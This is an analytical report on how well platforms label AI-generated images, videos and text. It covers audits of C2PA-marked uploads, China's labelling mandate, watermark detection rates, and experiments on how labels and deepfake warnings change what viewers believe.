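In October 2025, before the EU and Californian duties began, Indicator tested how often platforms label marked AI content. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

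Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved since October. The failures occurred with particular combinations of tool, platform and upload device. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models.

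Both audits tested an easy case, in which someone posts a file to the platform straight from a large company's AI tool and isn't trying to hide that AI made it.

### What people actually see

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), a study from Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen, combined an upload test with a sample of real posts. At the end of August 2026, the researchers opened new accounts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and searched for 20 keywords, which returned 10,722 posts. Fifteen of the keywords, such as "war", "storm" and "politician", relate to the systemic risks that the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to limit. The other five, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai", were meant to find AI content directly.

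Three of the researchers then examined 500 randomly chosen posts by hand, 125 from each platform, using the European Commission's July guidelines to decide what counts as a deepfake. At least two of them coded each post separately, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They found 177 posts that were wholly or partly generated or manipulated, including 75 deepfakes. The 400 posts found with risk keywords included 43 of the deepfakes.

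Only 14 of the 43 (33%) carried the platform's own label. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views and included fabricated war footage and many fake scenes with politicians.

The 33% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 43 deepfakes. Even if those were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. Rates for single platforms ranged from 20% to 50%, but each is based on too few posts to support a ranking. The researchers also counted a post as AI only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the best fakes. Five posts in which they saw no clear signs did carry an AI label. The direction of this bias is unclear, since a fake that fools an expert may still have a readable mark.

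The full set of posts shows how common labels are, though not how many are missing.

| Platform | Posts with an AI label, AI keywords | Posts with an AI label, risk keywords | Labels visible without opening the description | Test uploads labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 74% | 19% | 60% | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 50% | 11% | 100% | 10 of 17 |
| X | 18% | 1% | 100% | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 33% | 5% | 82% | 5 of 8 |

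A low figure in the first two columns may mean that a platform labels little of its AI content or that it hosts little. X is the only one of the four platforms that does not require users to declare AI content. On Instagram and TikTok, users had added about 40% of the labels themselves.

### Seventeen files and ten tools

The last column comes from a controlled test on 21 September. The researchers asked ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic picture or video of a person walking down a street. They posted the 17 files from an empty account and checked for labels a day later. YouTube received only the eight videos, so there were 59 uploads in total. The platforms labelled 36, or 61%.

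| Tool | Marks in the files | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | C2PA, SynthID | 7 of 7 |
| Grok | C2PA | 6 of 7 |
| CapCut | C2PA | 5 of 7 |
| HappyHorse | Chinese AIGC field | 3 of 4 |
| Meta AI | IPTC field | 2 of 3 |
| Runway | C2PA, SynthID | 2 of 3 |
| OpenAI | C2PA, with SynthID on the image | 4 of 7 |
| Adobe | C2PA | 4 of 7 |
| Luma | Visible logo only | 2 of 7 |
| Kling AI | Chinese AIGC field | 1 of 7 |

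The platforms labelled 28 of the 38 uploads that had C2PA metadata (74%) but only 4 of the 11 that had China's AIGC field. TikTok labelled the videos from both Chinese tools but did not label Kling's picture. The uploads with the Chinese field came from only two tools and one prompt, so it isn't clear whether any platform reads the field or recognised something else.

TikTok says it uses C2PA metadata, but it did not label either OpenAI file, even though both files' manifests passed the public C2PA checker. YouTube labelled every OpenAI item in March but did not label OpenAI's video in September. That video came from OpenAI's developer playground, which may behave differently from ChatGPT. Each tool supplied at most one picture and one video, so a single software update could change a whole row of the table.

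### Where the labels go missing

The upload test gives rough values for the four shares that make up coverage: marks applied, marks that survive, marks read and labels shown.

Fifteen of the 17 files had a machine-readable mark, and they accounted for 52 of the 59 uploads (88%). That is much better than the 38% found among fifty image generators before the law applied, though this test covered only ten popular tools. No marks were lost before upload, because the researchers posted the original files. The platforms labelled 34 of the 52 marked uploads (65%), but the test doesn't show whether they failed to read the other marks or read and ignored them. Those 34 are about 58% of all uploads, and two labels on Luma's unmarked files, perhaps from an AI detector, bring the total to 61%.

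Six of the 34 labels apparently appeared only in the post's description, where a viewer has to tap once or twice to find them. Excluding those six, the platforms visibly labelled 54% of the marked uploads.

Real deepfakes were labelled much less often, at 33%. If platforms also turn about 65% of the marks they receive into labels in ordinary use, then at most about half of those deepfakes arrived with a readable mark. The true share is probably lower, since the people who posted them may have added some of the 14 labels themselves. The deepfakes without a readable mark came from tools that add none, or lost their marks through editing, screenshots or earlier reposts. Losses before upload therefore look somewhat larger than losses on the platform, though both estimates rest on about 50 items.

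The researchers also downloaded their posts again where the platforms allowed it. Most of the metadata was gone, but OpenAI's and Google's checking tools still detected their own signals. A platform can still label a post if it reads the metadata before removing it. But if someone saves a labelled Instagram video and posts it on YouTube, YouTube may receive a file with no metadata. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added its own AI signal to downloaded files.

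Many advertisers are deployers with their own duty to label deepfakes in the EU. Resemble AI, which sells an AI detector, checked Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands. It flagged 3,379 files as AI, and only two of them disclosed AI use (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). 70% of the AI material was built to look real. Not every AI advertisement is a deepfake, and the detector surely made some mistakes, but even if half its flags were wrong, there would still be only two disclosures in about 1,700 files.

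### Ten months of the Chinese mandate

China's law binding AI providers, platforms and users all together has been in force longer than any other of its kind. *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that in the first four months the main AI services labelled more than 150 billion items and the leading social platforms labelled more than 220 million.

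Providers were evidently complying on a huge scale. The ratio of the second number to the first is meaningless, though, because most of the 150 billion items are presumably chatbot answers and drafts that nobody posted.

The platforms' 220 million labels average about 1.8 million a day. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, which reviews nearly ten months of enforcement, puts daily video uploads across the Chinese internet at more than 130 million. If every label had gone on a video, platforms would have labelled about 1.4% of uploads. Calculating a coverage rate would also require knowing how many of the unlabelled videos were AI-generated, which a platform could learn only by finding the content its own systems had missed.

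Regulators have relied on enforcement campaigns. The internet regulator targets services that don't label AI content and tools that remove labels, while the police focus on people who spread AI-made false news. One campaign removed 960,000 items in two months, though not all were unlabelled AI content. A researcher found many unlabelled AI videos on the social network Rednote in February 2026, and the review's author found more on Rednote and WeChat in early June. These were personal observations without a counted sample, but they were made after repeated campaigns.

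Platforms also mislabel human work as AI. Writers complain that Rednote and Weibo flag work they wrote themselves, and some digital artists livestream themselves drawing to prove that they made a picture. When a file has no metadata, platforms fall back on detection tools, which are weak. The review cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully generated images and 55% when AI had changed only part of a real image.

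Rednote has gone further than the law seems to require. Between January and April 2026 it handled more than a million cases of AI misconduct, including over 800,000 accounts run by AI. Because its appeal depends on people talking to other people, it has a stronger commercial reason to look for AI misconduct than a platform that earns money from traffic alone.

Users have a cheap way out. Xinhua's reporters found label-removal tools on sale from 9.9 yuan, about $1.40.

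No binding Chinese standard sets the share of AI content that a platform must detect. The national standard specifies the size of a label's characters but not how accurate detection must be, and the official guidance on detection is voluntary and vague. Inspectors therefore have no threshold for judging a platform. The review concludes that regulators in practice keep non-compliance within a tolerable range.

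EU data don't show what share of AI content is labelled either. Platforms must report their moderation decisions to a public database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter it for labelling decisions. Only Instagram's entries could be usefully broken down for synthetic media, and nearly all of its synthetic media entries recorded removals or demotions.

The Chinese metadata does seem to help investigators, and this benefit doesn't depend on viewers seeing a label. Xinhua cites a university team's finding that in one cross-border case of AI-made false news, the time needed to trace responsibility fell from an average of 72 hours to 12, though this is a single case reported by state media.

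### Detecting marked text

None of these audits tested text posts. A platform can't check text for a watermark without the provider's key or detector, so for now whether AI text is labelled depends mostly on the person who posts it. The available tests of text watermarks measure only whether a detector with the right key would work.

Nemecek and colleagues found that the open-source version of SynthID-Text caused almost no loss of quality, but their detector missed many of the marked texts. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, it found 39% of marked prose passages 200 tokens long, or roughly 150 English words. At 400 tokens, it found 56% of passages from one model and 59% from the other. Nobody had edited these passages, and the detector is likely to do worse on edited text.

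For code, detection was close to guesswork. The researchers measured the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance. Prose reached 0.78 and 0.82 on the two models, and code reached 0.55 and 0.57. Code carries little of the watermark in any case, and most of the programs were short. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so no detector could tell the two versions apart.

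The watermark's small effect on quality and its weak signal are connected. In the configuration the researchers tested, the watermark leaves the model's probabilities alone and only steers the random choice among likely words. When another model compared marked and unmarked answers to 500 prompts, it chose the marked ones 50.1% of the time for one of the watermarked models and 51.5% for the other. SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting, which is easier to detect but changes what the model is likely to write.

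Commercial systems may do better than these figures, because the researchers used two small open-weight models and a simple average instead of the trained detector in Google's open-source package. But the difficulty with code comes from the method, and the EU's marking duty covers code as well as prose.

### How much of the change to credit to law

Platforms were labelling AI content well before the laws of 2026. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) counted more than 360 million labelled items that people viewed on Facebook in 29 days of October 2024, and more than 330 million on Instagram, but did not give the total amount of AI content. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found that the published rules of just over two-thirds of 40 popular platforms addressed AI content in spring 2025. The improvement between Indicator's two audits also came before August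 2026.

YouTube's largest change also came before the August laws. *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) announced that from May, YouTube would automatically label realistic AI videos when its systems detected them and the uploader had declared nothing. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* noted that the company had not presented this as compliance. In the Maastricht and St. Gallen data, YouTube's share of labelled posts rises sharply for videos uploaded from July onwards, which fits the new detector at least as well as the August laws.

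A change before a law's start date can still be an effect of that law, because companies prepare. The dates alone therefore settle little.

Instagram has changed most since March. The fairest comparison is limited to Google, Meta and OpenAI, the three companies whose tools appear in both tests. Instagram labelled one in seven of their images in March and all five of their files in September. If its rate had still been one in seven, the chance of it labelling all five would have been about 1 in 17,000, although uploads from one account on one day are not really independent. In September, TikTok labelled three of five files from these companies and YouTube one of two, which is no clear change from March.

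No law required Instagram to improve by September. It may have been preparing for California's platform duty, which starts in January 2027, or responding to users or bad publicity.

The same uncertainty applies to Meta's newest rules. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reported that, around the start of September, Instagram told accounts built around an AI persona to declare it or stop being recommended. On 2 December it extended the penalty to individual posts with undeclared realistic AI content (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Facebook did the same that day. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) adds that Facebook notifies the person who posted, offers a review and restricts the whole page after repeated failures.

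Meta says people want to know when content is AI-generated. The date was also the EU's deadline for providers to mark the output of existing systems, and it came a month before California's platform duty took effect. Whatever the motive, the penalty gives people a new reason to declare AI content.

OpenAI's EU-only text watermark is still clearer evidence of a law's effect than any of these dates, because general progress in technology would not explain why the watermark is limited to the EU.

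The existing audits can't be combined into one before-and-after series. Indicator tested LinkedIn and Pinterest but not X, while the later study tested X but not LinkedIn or Pinterest. One used three companies' tools and the other used ten, and the share of uploads labelled depends heavily on the mix of tools. No published audit yet covers the period since 2 December.

A sound study would post new files from a fixed list of tools, including small ones, to the same platforms at regular intervals, using the same devices and several accounts. It would check each file's marks before upload and after download to find where marks were lost. Detecting a rise from 61% to 75% with reasonable confidence would take about 175 uploads in each round, three times as many as in September.

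Above all, a study of the law's effect would need a comparison group that the law doesn't reach. If platforms apply California's duty only in California, posts from elsewhere could serve as that group. Researchers could post identical files from California and from a country without such a duty in December 2026, and again after 1 January. If labelling rose only in California, the law would be the likely cause. If it rose equally in both places, the platforms might have extended California's rule to everyone or been improving anyway, and the researchers would need the companies' internal records to tell which.

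## What a missing label tells a viewer

Most posts on a social network have no AI label, and some viewers will assume that an unlabeled picture is a real photograph. How often they are right depends on how much of the content is AI-made and how much of that the platforms label.

### The chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made

Let *a* be the share of all posts that are AI-made and *q* the coverage of those posts. Assume for now that platforms never label a human-made post by mistake. Out of 100 posts, 100*a* are AI-made, and 100*a*(1 − *q*) of these have no label. Platforms have labelled 100*aq* posts, so 100(1 − *aq*) posts remain without a label. Dividing the first unlabelled group by the second gives

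**chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made = a(1 − q) / (1 − aq)**

If 30% of posts are AI-made, the formula gives these results:

| Coverage | Chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 33%, the rate for deepfakes in the August 2026 sample | 22% |
| 61%, the rate for test uploads in September 2026 | 14% |
| 90% | 4% |

At the coverage researchers measured for real deepfakes, a missing label should barely change a viewer's mind. A label is close to proof that a post is AI-made, but a missing label is only weak evidence that it isn't, unless coverage is very high. That evidence gets weaker as AI content spreads. If 60% of posts were AI-made and 61% of those were labelled, an unlabelled post would still have a 37% chance of being AI-made. That is higher than the 30% chance for any post if AI content were half as common and nothing were labelled.

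### When the deceptive posts go unlabelled

The formula assumes every AI post is equally likely to get a label, but people who want to deceive will avoid marks if they can.

Suppose that 30 of 100 posts are AI-made, 29 of them harmless and one meant to deceive, and that platforms label 90% of harmless AI posts and 10% of deceptive ones.

| Type of post | Posts | With a label | Without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
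| Human-made | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Harmless AI | 29 | 26.1 | 2.9 |
| Deceptive AI | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| All | 100 | 26.2 | 73.8 |

Overall, labels cover 87% of AI-made posts, and only 3.8 of the 73.8 unlabelled posts, or 5%, are AI-made. Yet deceptive posts now make up 1.2% of unlabelled posts, compared with 1% of all posts before labelling began.

This happens because labelling removes harmless posts from the unlabelled group faster than it removes deceptive ones. Deceptive posts become rarer in that group only if platforms label them at a higher rate than posts overall, which here is 26.2%. If platforms labelled all 29 harmless AI posts, the deceptive share of unlabelled posts would rise slightly further, to 1.3%. At the original labelling rates, that share would reach 3.1% if 79 of the 100 posts were harmless AI content and only 20 were human-made.

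The number of unlabelled deceptive posts fell from 1 to 0.9, so viewers don't meet more fakes than before. The harm comes only if people trust unlabelled posts more than they used to. Such a post is now less likely to be AI-made, but it is no less likely to be deceptive.

### What people infer from a missing label

Psychologists first measured this mistake with news headlines. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues put fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines and found that people then believed the headlines without warnings a little more. They called this the implied truth effect, and Google later cited it as a reason to sign genuine photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings in their first experiment lowered belief in the headlines that carried them by 0.032 and raised belief in the others by 0.011.

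Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested the same idea with AI labels in *Implied Authenticity Effect*. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve mock Instagram posts. Six had real news photographs, and six had AI-made or AI-altered pictures that had circulated online, such as one of Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the boxing ring. One group saw no labels. For the other two groups, three of the six AI pictures were labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants then rated whether the event in each picture had happened.

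Both labels lowered ratings of the pictures that carried them by about 0.09 on a 0-to-1 scale (0.27 standard deviations). The wording made no measurable difference. Ratings of unlabeled pictures rose by 0.019 (0.057 standard deviations), about a fifth as much as ratings of labeled pictures fell.

Part of that rise was justified. Half of all the pictures were real, but two-thirds of the nine without a label were, so viewers who knew these numbers should have trusted the unlabelled pictures considerably more. The participants didn't know them. The rise was 0.024 for real photographs and a statistically insignificant 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures. The sample was too small to show whether the two really differ, but nothing in it suggests that labels mainly increased trust in the fakes.

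These effect sizes allow a rough estimate of when labelling does more harm than good. If platforms label a share *c* of deceptive pictures, average belief in them changes by −0.091*c* + 0.019(1 − *c*). The change is zero when *c* is about 17%, or about 11% with the smaller figure for AI pictures. Below that, labels would on average make deceptive pictures slightly more believable. The measured 33% for deepfakes is above both thresholds, while the 10% in the earlier example is below them. The estimate assumes that the extra trust in unlabelled pictures stays the same as coverage grows, but it could well increase, because people who see labels everywhere have more reason to rely on them.

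Larger studies point the same way. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. When only some of the AI pictures had labels, people found the unlabelled content more authentic. The labels also made people less willing to believe and share labelled posts, even when their claims were true.

An AI label describes how a picture was made, but viewers seem to treat it as a judgment of whether the story is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people true and false claims, each with an AI-made or human-made picture. Labelling the AI pictures made people less likely to believe the false claims shown with them, as lawmakers hope. But it also made participants more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures, and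 more hesitant about true claims with AI pictures. A real photograph of a ten-year-old flood in another town, captioned as this morning's flood in this town, would get no AI label however well the marking system worked.

The confusion may be worse for text. Lin and Zhang showed 433 people correct and incorrect science posts, with and without a notice of AI use. The notice made the correct posts seem less credible and, according to The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible*, made the incorrect ones seem more credible. This is a single experiment, and its second result conflicts with most research on pictures.

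### What people do with a label they have seen

The case for labels assumes that people will disregard a fake once they know it is one. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, using videos of two fictional confessions. In one, a local official seems to admit on a hidden camera that he took a bribe. In the other, a vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. They filmed a real version of each with an actor and made a deepfake from the same script. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". The table gives the share who then judged the person guilty and cited what they had seen in the video as the reason.

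| Video | No warning | Told that it was a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86% | 47% |
| Official, real | 90% | 66% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 88% | 56% |
| Influencer, real | 83% | 79% |

The warning cut the deepfakes' influence by a third or more, but about half the viewers still relied on a confession they had been told was fake. In a control group whose version of the official's video had noise over the incriminating words, only 10% judged him guilty. Some viewers did not believe the warning, but that only partly explains why viewers still relied on the confession. Half of those who accepted that the influencer's video was a deepfake still believed the confession. Each of these groups had only 34 to 60 people. Participants also knew little about the characters beyond the video, so some may have treated the video as part of the story they were supposed to judge.

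Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) reduced that problem in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* by also giving 1,250 British participants a written account of a hit-and-run accident. In a deepfake video, a witness then named a politician as the driver. A warning lowered the politician's perceived guilt, but people who saw the video with a warning still thought the politician guiltier than people who only read the account. In both studies the warning filled the screen before the video began, so a small label in the corner of a post probably does less.

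A deepfake may also damage a reputation whether or not viewers believe it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports that fact-checks made viewers less likely to think a political deepfake was real, but did not repair their feelings about the politician. Those feelings had mostly faded by the end of the week.

Labels seem to make even less difference with arguments than with events. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans messages about public policies. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, the messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, and most people believed the label. That isn't obviously a failure, because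 an argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, similarly found that labels made content seem less accurate but didn't change people's support for policies or their general concern about misinformation.

### Why creators would rather not disclose

If labels make people trust and share a post less, anyone whose income depends on attention has a reason to avoid them. Carney, Riveros and Tully studied TikTok creators who disclosed AI use. According to a summary by Prolific, a company that recruits participants for research, engagement fell after disclosure, mainly because viewers felt less connected to creators who seemed to have made less effort. Creators could soften the effect by showing how much work they had put in. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a second 2026 study,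 by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, as evidence that labelled posts can lose engagement.

The Dutch technology news site IO+ describes the same problem in *Read this AI slop*, complaining that readers dismiss its articles as "AI slop" as soon as it names an AI author, although a human always reviews the text. IO+ is defending its own articles, but its complaint fits the experiments.

The amount of detail in a label seems to matter less than whether there is a label at all. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 people saw AI pictures with basic, moderate or very detailed labels. More detail made the labels seem more transparent but didn't change engagement. The study compared labels with each other, so it doesn't contradict the finding that having a label reduces views. It suggests that platforms could tell viewers which part of a picture AI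 had changed without creators losing more views.

A penalty for unlabeled AI posts can outweigh the views lost by labeling if platforms catch enough of them. Suppose an AI post would get 100,000 views without a label and 90,000 with one, and a platform cuts the post to 20,000 views if it finds that the creator didn't label it. A creator who doesn't label the post expects 100,000 − 80,000*p* views, where *p* is the chance of getting caught. Labeling gets more views on average once *p* exceeds 12.5%. If the label reduced views by 30% instead of 10%, *p* would have to exceed 37.5%.

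Instagram and Facebook have used a penalty of this kind for undeclared realistic AI posts since 2 December. It should work well on people who upload a file straight from a large company's tool, since the platform can read the mark. Creators who take a screenshot first are much harder to catch. So the loss of engagement falls mainly on people who are honest or careless, which gives them a reason to learn how to remove the mark.

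### When silence becomes suspicious

In some markets, honest people disclose without any law, because everyone else draws conclusions from silence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this theory in 1981. Suppose five people are selling used cars worth €5,000, €4,000, €3,000, €2,000 and €1,000, and each has a mechanic's report that proves the value. Buyers who see no reports would pay the average, €3,000, so the owner of the best car shows the report. Buyers now know that the other four cars are worth €2,500 on average, so the owner of the €4,000 car shows a report too. The average of the rest falls to €2,000, and the process continues until only the owner of the worst car is silent and buyers know that car is worth €1,000.

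AI labels can't spread this way. Someone who posts a picture gains nothing by proving that it is AI-made, since viewers would then trust and share it less. The theory does apply to signatures showing that a photograph came from a camera. A photo agency that can prove this will want to, and viewers might then start to wonder about agencies that don't.

But buyers in the example know that every seller has a report, while viewers can't assume that every genuine photograph has a signature. A picture may lack one because somebody took it in 1998, because the phone doesn't sign, or because an editing program or a platform dropped the metadata. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 pictures are genuine and ten are fakes, which never have a camera signature.

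| Genuine pictures with a signature | Chance that an unsigned picture is fake |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |

Even when nine in ten genuine pictures are signed, an unsigned one is ten times more likely to be genuine than fake. Viewers would be right to suspect unsigned pictures only when nearly everyone signs.

Signing is far from universal. *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, a July 2026 blog post by the software engineer Goedecke, quotes figures from FotoForensics, a site for examining suspicious pictures. The site receives about a dozen files with C2PA metadata a week, or some 600 of the 900,000 pictures it processes in a year. That is less than 0.1%, and nearly all of those 600 are AI-made. People send the site unusual pictures, often after a platform has stripped the metadata, so its figures understate how many files were originally signed. But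 they are a fair guide to what someone checking a picture from the internet will find.

### Whether marking is useful before everyone does it

Goedecke concludes that signing only AI images is "pointless", because anyone trying to pass off an AI picture as a photograph can remove the signature. Goedecke thinks C2PA will become useful when every camera and phone signs by default and every social network keeps the metadata. C2PA manifests take up tens or hundreds of kilobytes each, so a network that stored 100 kilobytes for each of a billion new pictures a day would need about 36 petabytes of extra storage a year. Getting both cameras and networks to adopt the standard will take years and probably more regulation. Until then, Goedecke expects companies to invest in signing partly because it looks like action on AI safety.

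Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, accept much of this for signed metadata. They note that to deter people from removing it, a checker would have to treat its absence as suspicious, so everything would need it. But they argue that critics of watermarks ask the wrong question, because a watermark too weak to settle whether one essay is AI-made can still show how much AI text a large collection contains. They compare this to epidemiologists testing a city's wastewater instead of every resident.

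A watermark detector can estimate how much of a collection is marked even when its flags on individual texts are unreliable. In a test of open-source text watermarking by Nemecek and colleagues, the detector found 39% of marked passages of about 150 words and wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked ones. Suppose a site that hosts scientific papers ran that detector on 10,000 abstracts and it flagged 480. If a share *x* of the abstracts had the watermark, then 0.39*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*) = 0.048, so *x* is 10%. Random variation would move that estimate by only about one percentage point either way. But 90 of the 480 flags would be false, so nobody should accuse an author on the basis of a flag.

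Such an estimate would cover only the providers whose detectors the site had. Editing would lower the 39%, so the site would underestimate the total. An apparent rise in AI text might also occur because another company had started marking its output. A university that wants to know how much its students rely on AI, or a music service worried about the number of generated songs, could still learn a lot from an imperfect mark.

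Partial marking has other uses that don't depend on what a missing mark means. A platform can recommend marked posts less often, or a search engine can let users leave out marked pictures. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that platforms already label enough posts to make it possible to filter low-quality AI content this way. Susser and colleagues add that marks make it harder to spread synthetic content in bulk, since a watermark is easy to remove from one picture but laborious to remove reliably from a million. A mark can also be evidence in court, where experts can explain what it proves and the other side can challenge them.

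Goedecke is right about a viewer who wants to know whether one unlabelled picture is real. But "pointless" goes too far, because a label on a fake posted as a joke keeps viewers from mistaking it for a real picture, even if no camera signs its photographs.

One use that Susser and colleagues propose could backfire. A platform might publish its overall share of AI content so that users know how careful to be. Clark and Lewandowsky tested a similar measure, a general reminder that deepfakes exist. It didn't make people more likely to identify the deepfake, but it did make them give less weight to the real confession. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings altogether. A measured percentage is more informative than a vague reminder, so the result may not carry over, but a platform should test the effect of publishing one before doing so.

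### People who cannot sign or do not want to

As more people sign their content, a missing signature counts more against those who don't. C2PA recognises this in its own assessment of possible harms, where it says that content isn't untrustworthy just because it lacks credentials and that some creators will have legitimate reasons not to use the tools. It expects this to matter most once the standard is widely used.

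Signing may not work on older phones or in pirated software, which people in poorer countries are more likely to use. Since version 2.0 of the C2PA standard, a trusted signature has to come from a product whose certificate leads back to C2PA's trust list. Earlier versions let a tool sign on behalf of a person or organisation that wasn't on any list. C2PA acknowledges that the change may make it harder for individuals and small media organisations to sign in their own name.

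A platform that demoted unsigned pictures would burden people in some countries far more than others. Suppose 95% of genuine photographs from one country had signatures and 20% of those from another did, only because people in the second country owned cheaper phones. The platform would demote 5% of the first country's genuine photographs and 80% of the second's.

Other people could sign but have good reason not to. C2PA warns that someone may be able to find an older manifest after its owner has deleted details from the current one, and that governments could use the system for surveillance, including by passing laws. Watermarks raise a similar worry. Susser and colleagues explain that pictures, audio and video have room for a watermark that identifies the customer's account as well as the tool. They think the value of such tracking could be the economic incentive that makes watermarks widespread.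 Personal watermarks are less realistic for text, which has much less room.

Goedecke isn't much troubled by the whistleblower case. Goedecke argues that careful sources already strip metadata from their pictures and can strip a C2PA manifest just as easily, and that a signature would protect them from the charge that a picture is AI-made. But a source who strips the manifest loses that protection. Goedecke also wants unsigned photographs to be "rare and suspicious", which would force the source to choose between staying anonymous and being believed.

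Some methods partly protect the identity of the person who took a picture. A camera can prove that a device of its make took the picture without revealing which device, as Google's Pixel 10 does. A newspaper can also check the original privately, remove the identifying details and publish the picture under its own signature, so that readers rely on the newspaper's reputation. This second method helps sources the newspaper is willing to work with, but does little for someone who films a beating and posts it directly.

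### Denying real footage

Because deepfakes exist, anyone caught on film can claim that the video is fake. Scholars call this advantage for liars the liar's dividend. In January 2021, for example, some of Donald Trump's supporters dismissed a genuine video of his election concession as fake.

Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments give some idea of how well such a claim works when it looks official. When they told viewers that the real video of the official was a deepfake, the share who judged him guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. For the influencer, the share fell only from 83% to 79%, which could easily be chance. A false label can discredit true evidence, at least sometimes. False labels also occur outside the laboratory, as when Chinese platforms label human work as AI.

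A signature helps against this when the footage has one. But a politician incriminated by unsigned footage can now argue that a genuine video would have been signed. In the example of 1,000 pictures, that argument is almost worthless while few people sign. When 90% of genuine pictures are signed, it is still wrong ten times out of eleven, but it sounds much more reasonable.

Labels with narrower wording would give people less basis for dismissing genuine pictures as fake. "No origin information available" is accurate for nearly every old photograph and every screenshot, while a blank space next to a signed picture leaves viewers guessing. Anja Bechmann, who chaired the EU working group on labels, has raised the related concern that labels may create needless distrust as AI becomes a normal part of making content, in a statement from Aarhus University. If most genuine photographs go through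 some AI editing, a bare "AI" label will become common on them, and people who want to dismiss one will be able to cite the label.
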